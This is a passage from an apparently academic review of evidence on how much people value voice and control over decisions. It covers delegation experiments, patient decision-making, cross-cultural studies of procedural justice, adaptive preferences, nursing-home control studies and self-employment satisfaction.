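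We can therefore learn little from either experiment about whether a defendant benefits from speaking when it doesn't change the sentence. A direct test would randomly vary how judges listen to people without changing their decisions. This would be difficult to arrange, partly because judges have so much discretion. MacQueen and Bradford mention judges as a standard example of people who may not carry out an experiment as designed.

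### What to check in a field trial

The first thing to check is how many people received the treatment. If a script raises drivers' satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations but only 40% of officers use it, the average difference between the groups will be 0.08, which a small trial would probably miss. Hidden observers or recordings are the best evidence of what officers did. Supervisors monitored the officers in Queensland, but the researchers in Scotland could watch only some of the officers in their trial.

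Clustering matters here as it did with the Swiss cantons, because people stopped at the same roadblock meet the same officers. If each cluster contributes m people, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same cluster, then n answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The Queensland trial had about 46 replies per roadblock. If ρ were 0.05, its 2,746 replies would be worth only about 850. The researchers used ordinary tests that treat every reply as independent. With this correction, the effect on satisfaction would still be about 2.6 times its standard error, but the effect on compliance would be only about equal to its standard error and could easily be due to chance. In the trial on high-crime streets, the 28 officers may matter more than the 120 streets, because one exceptionally good or bad officer could affect many streets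 at once.

Random assignment also makes only the original groups comparable, and the people who choose to answer a questionnaire may still differ between groups. A low response rate is less worrying if it is similar in both groups and the researchers know something about the people who didn't reply. MacQueen and Bradford had no information about the people who didn't reply to their questionnaire. Police records avoid this problem because they cover everyone, but they depend on what officers write down and whether people complain.

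Even people who don't care about procedures benefit when officers use less force, so a fall in the use of force doesn't measure v. An improvement in drivers' opinions of an officer who listened to them comes closer. A breath-test trial could measure v more directly by offering drivers two queues, a fast one with the ordinary test and a slower one in which the officer explains the stop and asks for their views. Drivers who knowingly joined the slower queue would be giving up time for fair treatment.

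## Measuring when people prefer that someone else decide

More than a quarter of the people in Freundt and colleagues' lottery experiment would have given up money to let someone else choose. People may give up a choice to avoid the effort of deciding, or to avoid regret or blame if the result is bad. They may also trust the other person to choose better. Or they may not care who chooses, so that any small saving is enough to make them give up the choice.

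Suppose c is what a woman would pay for control itself, k is the effort she saves by delegating, r is the regret and blame she expects to avoid, t is how much better she expects the other person to choose, and m is any money she saves. Measured in pounds, she keeps the choice if

c > k + r + t + m

If c is £5 and r is £8, she delegates even though she values control. To find out why people delegate, researchers have to change one term and hold the others fixed.

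| Reason to delegate | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|
| Effort | Whether keeping the choice requires more thought |
| Regret or blame | Whether the person stays responsible after delegating |
| Trust | How well the other person chooses |
| Indifference | How much difference the choice makes, with a small reward for delegating |

### The effort of considering a choice

In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) varied how much effort a decision took. Their 674 online participants each faced 16 investment problems. In one, they could take a sure $2 or one of four gambles on a coin toss, the riskiest of which paid $6 or nothing. They could pay 25 cents to have their own choice, or let "Pat", a participant who had made common choices in an earlier study, decide for free. They didn't know what Pat had chosen.

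Participants who were seeing the problems for the first time, and would have to choose for themselves if they kept control, gave it up 55% of the time. Those who had already worked through the problems but would have to choose again gave up control 46% of the time. Those who had worked through the problems and could keep control by letting their earlier choice stand gave it up 31% of the time. Experience therefore accounts for nine points of the 24-point difference between the first and last groups, and having to choose again accounts for the other 15.

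Saving time can't easily explain the 15 points, because the two experienced groups took about equally long over the whole study. But asking people to choose again may have made them doubt their first choice. A further experiment with 365 people avoided this because nobody had seen the investments before. Half of them had to state a choice in every problem, even if they let Pat decide, so delegating saved them no thought. They gave up control 43% of the time, compared with 52% for the other half, who could avoid thinking by delegating. This nine-point difference is the cleaner estimate of how much the chance to avoid effort increases delegation.

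The 43% must have had other reasons. Many were probably close to indifferent, because in some problems all the gambles had the same average return as the sure payment. In those problems, a risk-neutral person who didn't care about control would save the 25 cents. Trust also mattered. When the experimenters told new participants that Pat made unusual choices, the share of choices they gave up fell from 56% to 39%.

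If considering a choice is a burden, a longer list of options might add to it, an effect psychologists call choice overload. A 2010 meta-analysis by Benjamin Scheibehenne and others found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. Alexander Chernev and others concluded in 2015 that overload was more likely when options were hard to compare or people didn't know what they wanted. So a long list alone is not enough to make people want someone else to choose.

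### Regret and blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people delegate to avoid punishment. In each group of four, one player, the dictator, could give everyone five points, or give nine each to herself and a second player and one each to the other two. She could also leave the decision to the second player, who would gain as much as she would from the unequal split. In some sessions, one of the two players who could end up with one point could pay to deduct up to seven points from the others.

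Only 17% of 35 dictators delegated the decision when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% of 36 when someone could. Dictators who chose the unequal split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose the unequal split, the dictators lost an average of 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96.

Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning dictators an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unequal one. A dictator who foresaw this could have valued control at one point and still delegated. The increase in delegation is good evidence that people fear punishment, but it doesn't show that they place no value on control.

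Regret may have the same effect even when nobody else would blame the person choosing. Steffel and Williams (2017), in *Delegating Decisions*, gave students free earphones and offered to choose for them. When the options were two similar pairs of earbuds, 28% let the experimenter choose, compared with 11% when the options were earbuds and larger headphones. In a hypothetical choice between doctors, making the choice harder raised delegation from 29% to 44%, and whether the choice was binding for a year made no clear difference. So people weren't only trying to save effort on trivial matters. Trust can't fully explain the pattern either, because when people imagined choosing between two films, making the choice harder raised the share who would ask a friend who had seen neither to choose from 30% to 54%.

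Steffel and Williams concluded that people delegate difficult choices to avoid regret. But they often made a choice difficult by offering two options that people liked about equally, which makes it matter less who chooses. Their most direct test asked people how much regret and disappointment they expected to feel if they chose a bad flavour of ice cream. Regret explained part of the effect of difficulty on delegation, but a much larger part was explained by neither emotion. That part could be due to the effort of choosing or to indifference between the options.

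A stronger test varies who is responsible while keeping the choice the same. Steffel's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (World Economic Forum, 2016) describes experiments in which people were less likely to delegate if they would still be officially responsible for the result, though delegating would have saved them the same effort either way. When all the options were unappealing, they delegated even to people with no relevant expertise, as long as those people could take the blame. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* reports that people were also two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it affected someone else rather than themselves.

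### When people delegate too little

People may keep a choice for themselves, even at a cost, if it takes little thought and brings little regret. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked 50 people to pick the winning shape from each of 120 pairs. A correct pick won £10 in half the trials and avoided a £10 loss in the rest. No rule governed which shape won, so participants could only guess. In each trial, they could instead hire an algorithm with a stated success rate and fee.

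Hiring the algorithm would have raised expected earnings in half the trials, but participants hired it in only about 29%. They failed to hire it in nearly half the trials where they should have, and hired it in only about 5% of those where they shouldn't have. Overconfidence explains some of this, since they thought they were right 57% of the time. With that belief accounted for, people would still forgo an estimated average of £2.50 to keep control when they could win money, and £3.53 when they could lose it.

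The difference between those two amounts was not significant, and the researchers took this as evidence against the idea that people delegate possible losses to avoid regret. However, participants never learned whether an individual pick had won, so they had little to regret. The experiment therefore left out two of the main reasons to delegate, which may be why these participants held on to control so much more than those who had to think about unfamiliar investments. Some may also have been reluctant to rely on an algorithm.

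Whether 29% is too little depends on what people want. Participants estimated fairly accurately how often they had made the more profitable decision about delegating, which suggests they knew they were losing money. If they gave up that money for control they enjoyed, they made no mistake.

### Patients who want information but not the final say

Patients who leave a decision to their doctor may do so for any of the four reasons. Wendy Levinson and others reported in 2005 that nearly all the American adults in a national survey wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions, but about half wanted the doctor to make the final decision. *Journey through the Decades*, a review of rectal cancer treatment, similarly reports that most people with colorectal cancer preferred a passive role, but most also wanted full information to feel involved.

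The share of patients who want the doctor to decide depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a survey in which 69% of about 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions agreed that they preferred to leave decisions to their doctor. *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients* found that 83% of 406 patients in Ethiopia agreed that the provider should make important decisions. Both questions invite people to agree, and neither mentions sharing the decision. *Kusankha Pamodzi*, a small study of cancer patients in Malawi, included sharing the decision as an option, and 70% chose it. Another 24% wanted the doctor to decide. Only 6% wanted to decide themselves, though 94% definitely wanted to know their chances.

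Some patients may simply expect the doctor to decide. In *Decision-Making of Older Patients in Context of the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, based on interviews with 34 older Germans, a 73-year-old woman said of her doctor that "if the decisions are important, then he makes them alone anyway". Her remark could reflect resignation as easily as trust. *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that about 60% of patients had the role they wanted and that the others generally wanted more say.

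Some patients may also leave decisions to their doctors because the doctors explain the options badly. Steffel and Williams asked students to imagine that they might need neck surgery after a car accident. When the description used medical jargon, 38% left the choice to the doctor, compared with 20% when it used plain language. Students who read the jargon remembered less, but the gap remained among those who remembered all the details.

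In the hardest medical decisions, people may want a choice that makes them feel worse. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) reports interviews with French and American parents whose infants had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it. Parents who felt that they had caused the death by choosing felt worse than those whose doctors had chosen.

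French and American parents differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran three laboratory studies with hypothetical decisions. These supported the same conclusion, though imagining such a decision is very different from making it. People disliked deciding, but they also resented giving up the option. Researchers might conclude that having to decide was good for parents if they asked only whether parents wanted the option, or that parents would be glad to lose it if they measured only distress.

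### Citizens who would rather not take part

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans don't want a bigger part in politics. They would rather leave decisions to people with nothing to gain from the outcome, and want influence mainly to stop politicians from taking advantage of them. If that is right, c is small for most citizens. Their wish for a say would be instrumental, based on distrust of politicians, and would fade if they had better ones.

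Michael Neblo and others replied in 2010 that people may be avoiding politics as it is now rather than participation itself. They invited Americans to discuss policy online with their member of Congress and found wide interest, including among young people and others who take less part in ordinary politics. This is good evidence that people's reluctance to participate depends on what they are asked to join. But a discussion with a politician offers voice, and someone may want that without wanting to make the decision.

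*Participation preferences of health service users in health care decision‐making* reports that most studies on health policy find that the public wants to be consulted but to leave the final decision to others, such as doctors or elected officials. So Hibbing and Theiss-Morse could be right that most people don't want to govern, and Neblo and others could also be right that people want to be heard.

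### Deciding who decides

A patient who asks her doctor to choose a treatment still exercises some control, because she chooses who makes the decision and may also be able to set limits or change her mind. But if this means that delegating is no evidence against the claim that people value control, then no behaviour could count against it, because people would be counted as valuing control whether they kept a choice or gave it up.

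It makes more sense to measure the value people place on the right to choose a treatment separately from the value they place on the right to choose who decides. Suppose a patient delegates the choice of treatment to her doctor. She would pay nothing to pick the treatment herself, but £100 to stop the hospital from putting the same doctor in charge without asking her. Her decision to delegate is good evidence that she doesn't value the right to choose the treatment, but it is no evidence about whether she values the right to choose who decides.

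The evidence that people value the second right, the power to take a decision back, is suggestive. Participants in the research on tragic choices resented losing an option they disliked using, and voters in an earlier experiment were more willing to take money for abstaining than for giving up the right to vote. But this power is also useful. If there is a 5% chance that the doctor will make a £1,000 mistake that the patient would catch, the power to overrule him is worth £50 to her even if she doesn't value control for its own sake.

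This power can also defeat the purpose of delegating. A parent who could overrule the doctors might feel responsible for not doing so, and people in Steffel's experiments were less willing to delegate when they stayed responsible. People who delegate to escape regret may therefore prefer an arrangement they can't reverse, while those who only want to save effort or benefit from expertise have less reason to give up the power to change their minds. Offering people a choice between reversible and irreversible delegation would help to show why they delegate and whether they want to be able to take the decision back.

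Participants in the delegation experiments gave up one choice at a time, so none of the experiments tested whether people would accept an authority, human or AI, that never asks. A person who let Pat decide all 16 investments had agreed to it 16 times. Researchers could ask people at the start how much they would need to be paid to hand over all 16 decisions at once, and compare that with the sum of their prices for handing over each one. If people wanted more for the whole set, part of the difference could be the value of being asked, and the rest would be the advantage of seeing each problem before deciding whether to trust Pat with it.

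## Comparing the desire for voice across cultures and individuals

Much of the evidence on voice and control comes from North America and western Europe, and psychologists disagree about whether people elsewhere care as much about deciding for themselves. The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, argue that autonomy is a basic need that everyone shares. Cultural psychologists reply that valuing personal choice is largely Western. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in 1991 that Westerners tend to see themselves as separate from others and want to act on their own wishes, while people in East Asia tend to see themselves as part of a group and want to fit in.

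*What Drives Whom* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) concludes that people from more interdependent cultures are most motivated by actions that begin with their group. In one study it describes, American factory workers performed better when each was responsible for their own work, and Chinese workers performed better when the group was responsible. If this is right, people may care about what their group controls without wanting much control for themselves, and experiments that offer only individual choices would miss that.

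### Choices made by mothers and classmates

*Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) reports the best-known evidence for the cultural view, from two experiments with Asian American and Anglo American children. In one, described in Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*, children aged seven to nine either picked a learning activity themselves or did one that someone else, such as their mother, had picked. In the other, fifth-graders played a computer maths game. Some chose trivial details, such as the icon for their game piece, while others were assigned the same icons.

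Anglo American children were less motivated when someone else chose for them than when they chose for themselves. Asian American children were more motivated when their mothers or classmates chose for them, but not when an experimenter or students at another school did.

The maths game comes close to isolating the value of choosing, because the choice of icon can't make the game any better. But the experiments measured motivation, not welfare. A child may work hard at a task her mother chose in order to please her, even if she would rather have chosen it herself.

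In *Who Makes the Choice*, Bao and Lam (2008) tested whether the child's relationship with the person choosing explained the result. They asked 56 children in Hong Kong about their after-school courses. The children had chosen 33 of the courses and their mothers the other 23. Among children who felt less close to their mothers than average, those who had chosen for themselves were clearly more motivated, but it made no reliable difference who had chosen when children felt especially close to their mothers.

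A mother who is close to her child may know which course the child would have picked, in which case the child loses nothing because the outcome is the same. Bao and Lam therefore ran an experiment in which 58 children solved word puzzles that they had either chosen or believed their mothers had chosen, with the puzzles matched across the groups. Choice again mattered less to children who were close to their mothers, and a third study found the same with teachers. The puzzle experiment assigned one whole class to each condition, so a difference between the classes could look like an effect of choice. Such a difference is less likely to explain why choice mattered mainly to children who were less close to their mothers.

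These results support only part of Iyengar and Lepper's finding. In the study of after-school courses, children who were close to their mothers did about as well when their mothers chose for them as when they chose for themselves. Because all the children were Chinese, the studies also can't show whether close relationships matter less to Western children.

### Two meanings of autonomy

In self-determination theory, a person is autonomous if she "fully accepts, endorses, or stands behind" what she does, whether or not she made the decision alone. A daughter who follows her parents' plan for her to take over the family shop is autonomous if she does so because she shares their hopes for it. A voter who must choose between two candidates she detests has little autonomy, even though she has a choice.

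Studies of the two kinds of autonomy have found different results. Bao and Lam's fourth study, of 99 children, measured autonomy as endorsement and found that it mattered to their motivation regardless of how close they were to their teachers. Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2013) found no significant relation between how independently Chinese adolescents made decisions and their well-being, whether or not the adolescents held collectivist values.

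Cross-national studies mostly use the broader sense. Valery Chirkov, Ryan and others found in 2003 that people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States reported greater well-being when they endorsed their own behaviour. Pan, Gauvain and Schwartz (2013) cite a similar link between autonomy and well-being among Canadians, Chinese Canadians and Singaporeans. A 2018 meta-analysis by Shi Yu and others found that the correlation was about as strong in East Asia as in the United States. These correlations don't show that autonomy makes people happier, because people who are happy for other reasons may find it easier to endorse their lives.

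Separating the two meanings removes most of the apparent contradiction. A child in Hong Kong can need autonomy and still be content with her mother's choice, if she accepts it as her own. The distinction does less to explain why the Asian American children did better with their mothers' choices than with their own. Deci and Ryan could answer that acting on a mother's choice also satisfies the need for relatedness. But if researchers infer a child's acceptance from her motivation, no result could count against the theory, so they have to measure acceptance separately. *The Chinese Classroom Paradox* did this and found that, in both China and the United States, accepting the teacher's values helped to explain why children who felt close to their teachers were more motivated.

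The distinction also limits what self-determination theory implies about v, the non-instrumental value of a procedure. People may endorse a decision because they like its content, so their autonomy depends partly on outcomes. Even if everyone needs autonomy in this sense, some people may not want the right to decide.

### Power distance and the lack of voice

Voice may also matter less to people who expect their superiors to decide. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used the term "power distance" for how far people accept unequal power as a natural part of society. *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) predicted that people would mind a lack of voice less where power distance was high.

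In two experiments, business students imagined working for a company that had just reorganized. Their new manager either consulted the staff before making decisions or announced decisions without consulting them. The students then rated how committed they would feel to the company, on a five-point scale in the comparison with China and a seven-point scale in the comparison with Mexico.

| Students | Not consulted | Consulted | Difference |
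|---|---|---|---|
| United States (136) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China (118) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States (183) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexico (114) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Commitment was similar across countries when the manager consulted people, but Americans reacted much worse when the manager did not. Consultation still raised commitment in every country, by a full point in Mexico. Differences between countries in the effect of voice explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in commitment.

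Brockner and colleagues also asked 244 students in Germany and 206 in Hong Kong about a recent dispute with another person. Students who had more voice in the dispute were more satisfied with how it ended, with a correlation of 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong. A survey of 253 employees at a drug manufacturer in Guangzhou, China, found the same pattern within one country. Among employees who were less accepting of unequal power, having a say correlated with commitment to the firm at 0.38. Among the rest, it had almost no relation to commitment, job satisfaction or performance.

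Only the two experiments isolate voice. The students in Germany and Hong Kong rated whether the other side had taken their wishes into account, and their satisfaction ratings included the outcome, so getting their way could have raised both ratings. The survey in Guangzhou asked employees how much "say or influence" they had, which is closer to decision control. Even in the experiments, students could reasonably expect that a manager who listened would make decisions that suited them better. Chinese students may have cared less about being heard, or had less hope that being heard would change anything.

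American and Chinese students also saw the managers differently. They rated, on a five-point scale, whether each manager tried to involve them in decisions. American students gave an average of 1.60 to the manager who announced decisions and 4.06 to the one who consulted, while Chinese students gave 2.90 and 3.56. The same descriptions therefore produced a difference in perceived voice of 2.46 points among Americans but only 0.66 among Chinese students.

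If the descriptions affected commitment only through perceived voice, we can divide one change by the other:

United States: 0.94 / 2.46 = 0.38

China: 0.33 / 0.66 = 0.50

On this rough calculation, losing a point of perceived voice reduced commitment at least as much in China as in the United States. In the second experiment, the ratios were 0.32 for the United States and 0.38 for Mexico. Brockner and colleagues reached a different conclusion by relating each student's perception of voice to the same student's commitment. That relationship was stronger among Americans, although the difference from Mexico was not significant. But they had not randomized perceptions, and a student who tends to think well of managers might rate both voice and commitment highly. It may also be wrong to assume, as the ratios do, that a point on the scale means the same in each country. So the experiments show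 that a manager who doesn't consult people damages commitment less in China and Mexico than in the United States, but they don't establish whether people there care less about voice or less readily feel that they lack it.

Brockner and colleagues explained the difference by norms, arguing that people object to having no voice when they think they ought to have one. They cite an experiment by Jerald Greenberg and others in which students who had no say in how their work was graded minded more if they had heard that students normally had one. This fits the earlier finding that people may mind lacking a voice more when they have been refused one than when they never thought of having one. It also suggests that some cultural differences could change quickly as people learn what others are offered.

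Other evidence is mixed. Lind, Tyler and Huo found in 1997 that voice was as closely linked to perceived fairness in cultures with high power distance as in those with low power distance. But in four later studies by the same researchers, good treatment increased support for an authority more among people who were less accepting of unequal power. Perhaps people in many cultures see voice as fair, but some are more willing to tolerate unfairness. In that case, people's reactions to a decision would differ more than their views of how fair it is.

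Research on workplace fairness more broadly shows the same pattern. A 2013 meta-analysis by Ruodan Shao and others, covering 32 countries and regions, found that fairness was more strongly related to employees' attitudes and behaviour in countries with low power distance and high individualism. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on a few unusual samples of students, though most such studies are surveys and can't show that fairness caused the reactions.

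### Differences between individuals

People in the same country also differ in how much they want control. In 1979, Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published a questionnaire that measures this desire and showed that it is distinct from locus of control. People with an internal locus of control believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions, while people with an external one attribute it to luck or to powerful people. So someone can badly want control while believing that she has none.

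Locus of control is probably better evidence about expected outcomes than about v. Someone who expects her efforts to succeed has a good instrumental reason to speak up. Thrall (2002), in *The effect of locus of control and type of voice on satisfaction*, had 259 undergraduates read a scenario in which their views either could or couldn't influence a decision. Those with an internal locus of control gave higher ratings of fairness, but the extra benefit of having influence didn't depend significantly on locus of control. Every scenario included some form of voice, so the study can't show who would most mind having none. Questionnaires may also be a poor guide to what people would give up for control, since in a lottery experiment, feelings of autonomy and control did not predict what participants paid to choose their own lotteries.

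Social value orientation, or how much a person cares about other people's outcomes compared with their own, better predicts reactions to voice. Researchers measure it by asking people to choose between divisions of points. For example, a person can take 480 points and give a stranger 480, take 540 and give 280, or take 480 and give 80. Researchers call people who consistently choose the equal division "prosocial", and those who consistently choose either of the others "proself".

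*The egocentric nature of procedural justice* (Van Prooijen, De Cremer and colleagues, 2008) found that voice mattered more to proselfs than to prosocials. In two experiments, Dutch students did a task and then either could or couldn't say how many lottery tickets they should receive. In the first, proselfs rated the fairness of their treatment 4.28 out of 7 when they had a voice and 2.75 when they didn't. Prosocials rated it 3.15 with a voice and 3.26 without, which was not a significant difference. The second experiment had a similar result. In a third, being refused a say in how to divide a group's money made both kinds of student more inclined to take revenge on the group, but the effect was about twice as large among proselfs.

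Proselfs might value voice more because they care more about winning. Van Prooijen and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, partly because proselfs didn't reliably ask for more tickets. But two people who ask for the same number may differ in how much they want them, and the one who wants them more has more reason to value the chance to ask. The researchers also surveyed Dutch employees and found that the fairness of pay procedures was more closely related to job satisfaction among proselfs, even after adjusting for how fair employees thought their pay was. This is better evidence of a non-instrumental motive, though employees may expect fair procedures to bring better pay later.

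The experiments don't show that prosocials are indifferent to procedures. Participants knew only how the experimenter had treated them, and prosocials may care more about whether other people get a hearing. A welfare measure based only on people's own treatment would leave out this concern.

### Pitfalls of comparison

Questionnaires that distinguish countries may be poor at distinguishing people. Brockner and colleagues measured how closely answers to their four questions about power distance agreed, using a statistic called alpha, which is close to 1 when agreement is high. In the comparison of the United States and China, alpha was 0.66 for everyone together but only 0.26 within each country. The questions could therefore detect a large gap between the two groups, but could not reliably identify which Chinese students accepted hierarchy more than others. This makes it harder to determine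 whether beliefs about power explain the difference between countries. In the comparisons with Mexico and Hong Kong, those beliefs predicted reactions to voice better than country did. In the comparison with China, neither had a significant effect once the analysis included both.

Translation is another difficulty. The Chinese students in that comparison answered in English. For the others, the researchers used back-translation, in which one person translates the questions and another translates them back to check the meaning. This catches mistakes in wording, but not differences in how people use a rating scale.

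People may also judge how much say they have by comparing themselves with those around them. Suppose a Mexican employee has a say in four decisions out of ten, where three is typical, and a German employee has a say in six, where seven is typical. If a survey asks whether they have "a lot of say", the Mexican employee may give the higher answer. Comparing averages across countries would then be misleading, even if comparisons between colleagues were sound. Questions about specific events, such as whether a manager asked for their opinion last month, are less prone to this problem.

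Students differ from most workers and from students in other places. The Americans in the comparison with China were MBA students at Columbia University, and the Chinese students were on an intensive course in international trade. Their reactions to an imaginary manager could depend on their age, work experience or career prospects as well as on culture.

A comparison of two countries can't separate culture from everything else that differs between them, such as wages, labour law or the risk of losing a job. The comparison of French and Japanese decision-makers has the same problem. Culture also varies within countries, and *Voice or Consistency* cites criticism of Hofstede for ignoring that variation. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010), in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, point out that middle-class Americans have more opportunities for choice and control than working-class Americans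 do. If a study compared American managers with Chinese factory workers, a difference of class could therefore look like one of culture.

Experiments in which people pay for control avoid some problems with rating scales, but they rely on the assumption that people's choices reveal what they want. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, questioned whether people in India and North America connect choice and preference in the same way. If a participant chooses what she thinks others expect of her, the price she offers may reflect those expectations more than how much she values deciding.

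## Testing whether the desire for control survives its loss

Students in China and Mexico reacted less badly than Americans to an imaginary manager who didn't consult them. One possible reason is that people want less control when they are used to having less. If so, someone who seems content without control, or offers little money for it, may still have lost something valuable. To test this, researchers have to follow people as they lose or gain control and see whether their desire for it changes.

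### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what a person can get. The person doesn't intend this shift, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains herself to want less. Elster also distinguished the shift from learning. A ladder should bring back the fox's appetite if he dislikes the grapes only because they are out of reach, but it won't if he has tasted them and knows they are sour.

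The economist Amartya Sen argued that happiness is a poor measure of deprived people's well-being because they may adapt by learning to take pleasure in very little. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed capabilities she thought everyone should have whether or not they ask for them, including control over their political and material environment. On her view, a person's contentment doesn't settle whether she should have a say.

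Uma Narayan, another philosopher, objected that people who accept restrictions may be bargaining. A woman may dislike a custom but follow it for what she gets in return. Treating her preference as adaptive would then override a decision she had thought about. Patients who leave decisions to their doctors could be making a similar bargain.

### Three predictions

Psychologists have made three predictions about people who lose control. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that they want it more, an effect he called reactance. In one of his experiments, participants liked a record more after learning they couldn't choose it as a gift.

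Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's work on learned helplessness suggests that people who lose control may stop trying to regain it. In 1967 they reported that dogs exposed to electric shocks they couldn't stop often failed to escape later shocks, even when escape was easy. They originally thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they reversed that explanation, concluding that passivity is the default response to prolonged distress and that what animals learn is that they have control. Under either explanation, someone who has stopped trying to get control may still want it.

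The remaining possibility is rationalization, in which people come to approve of the loss. Only rationalization produces adaptive preferences in Elster's sense.

These reactions may also follow one another. Camille Wortman and Brehm suggested in 1975 that people who expect to have control resist at first, then become helpless if resistance keeps failing. A survey taken a week after people lose control could therefore give the opposite result from one taken a year later.

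### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tested whether people's reactions to a restriction depend on how certain it is. In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

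Among students who drove often, those who thought the law was certain supported lower limits more than those who had read only about the experts did. Those who thought the law might fail supported lower limits less, by about the same amount. Students who rarely drove showed neither reaction.

To rule out the possibility that students had assumed a law nobody could stop must be a good one, the researchers had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Any clues about the ban's merits were the same for both groups. When the ban was certain, the group that read about the United States said they cared less about using a phone while driving than the India group did. When officials might still reject the ban, the United States group said they cared more than the India group, even if the chance of rejection was small.

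These are only first reactions. Nobody had lost anything yet, and both restrictions were minor and had an obvious safety benefit. Laurin and colleagues accept that people might not rationalize something more abhorrent, such as a law that let the state arrange all marriages. Still, the results are a reason for caution about surveys, because the same person might call a freedom important or unimportant depending on whether she thinks she could keep it. An authority, human or AI, might therefore gain approval just by making its control look permanent.

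Approval may also depend on not thinking about the loss. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare.

### Control in nursing homes

Nursing-home residents have lost control over much of their daily lives, often for good. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that having almost nothing to decide helped make residents frail, and that the damage might be reversible. They tested this in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

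World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* describes an experiment at a home in Connecticut. The researchers chose two floors because their residents were similar, then randomly decided which floor would get which treatment. The administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves, and second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them. Fourth-floor residents also picked a plant to look after and chose which night to see a film. On the second floor, the staff handed out the plants, watered them and decided who would see the film on which night.

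Three weeks later, raters judged that 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved, compared with 21% on the second floor. After 18 months, nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more highly. Seven of the 47 people in the fourth-floor group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second-floor group.

The difference in deaths attracted a lot of attention, but a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. Rodin and Langer published a correction in 1978 because they had overstated its significance. More basically, they randomized only two floors, so a kinder nurse or a flu outbreak on one of them could have produced the same results. The World Database of Happiness lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. The treatment also combined real choices with an encouraging talk, so we can't tell which one helped.

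Richard Schulz's 1976 experiment came closer to isolating control. Students visited residents of a retirement home for two months. Ten residents chose the timing and length of the visits, ten could not choose but were told the schedule in advance, ten had visits without warning, and the last ten had no visits. Residents who chose the schedule did better on measures of health and activity than those who had unannounced visits or no visits, but no better than those who knew when to expect a visitor. The benefit may therefore have come from predictability.

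*Effects of Unpredictability and Uncontrollability in the Induction of Learned Helplessness* also found that predictability can substitute for control. In this laboratory experiment, people exposed to noise they could neither control nor predict performed worse than people who heard no noise. Being able to control or predict the noise was enough to prevent this, although lack of control impaired performance more than lack of predictability.

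Schulz and Barbara Hanusa returned to the retirement home over the next few years. The two groups that had benefited declined sharply after the visits ended, while the other two stayed fairly stable. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the experiment had raised residents' expectations and then disappointed them. Residents of the Connecticut home, by contrast, could keep making decisions after the researchers left.

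In Schulz's study, residents who had chosen the visiting schedule later declined, but so did those who had known it without choosing it. The second group had no control to lose, and both groups lost their visitors, so losing control may not have caused the decline. With ten people in each group, comparing two groups would reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. Some later work was also small; *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents with 14 others.

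The nursing-home experiments suggest that passivity is partly reversible, which fits helplessness better than a lasting loss of interest in control. But they measured health and mood, and didn't establish whether residents wanted control for its own sake.

### The years after becoming self-employed

Surveys that follow people for years can show whether the benefits of gaining control last. Hanglberger and Merz (2015), in *Does self-employment really raise job satisfaction?*, used German survey data from 1984 to 2009, in which people rated their job satisfaction from 0 to 10 every year. They compared people's ratings before and after they moved from a job into self-employment.

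Self-employment seemed to raise satisfaction by 0.59 points when the analysis ignored how long people had been self-employed. A second analysis estimated satisfaction separately for each year around the switch to self-employment, and another did the same for job changes of every kind.

| Time | Becoming self-employed | Any change of job |
|---|---|---|
| Year before | −0.31 | −1.11 |
| First year | 0.75 | 0.35 |
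| Second year | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Third year | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Fourth year | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Fifth year or later | 0.15 | 0.06 |

(For job changes of every kind, the last row covers only the fifth year.)

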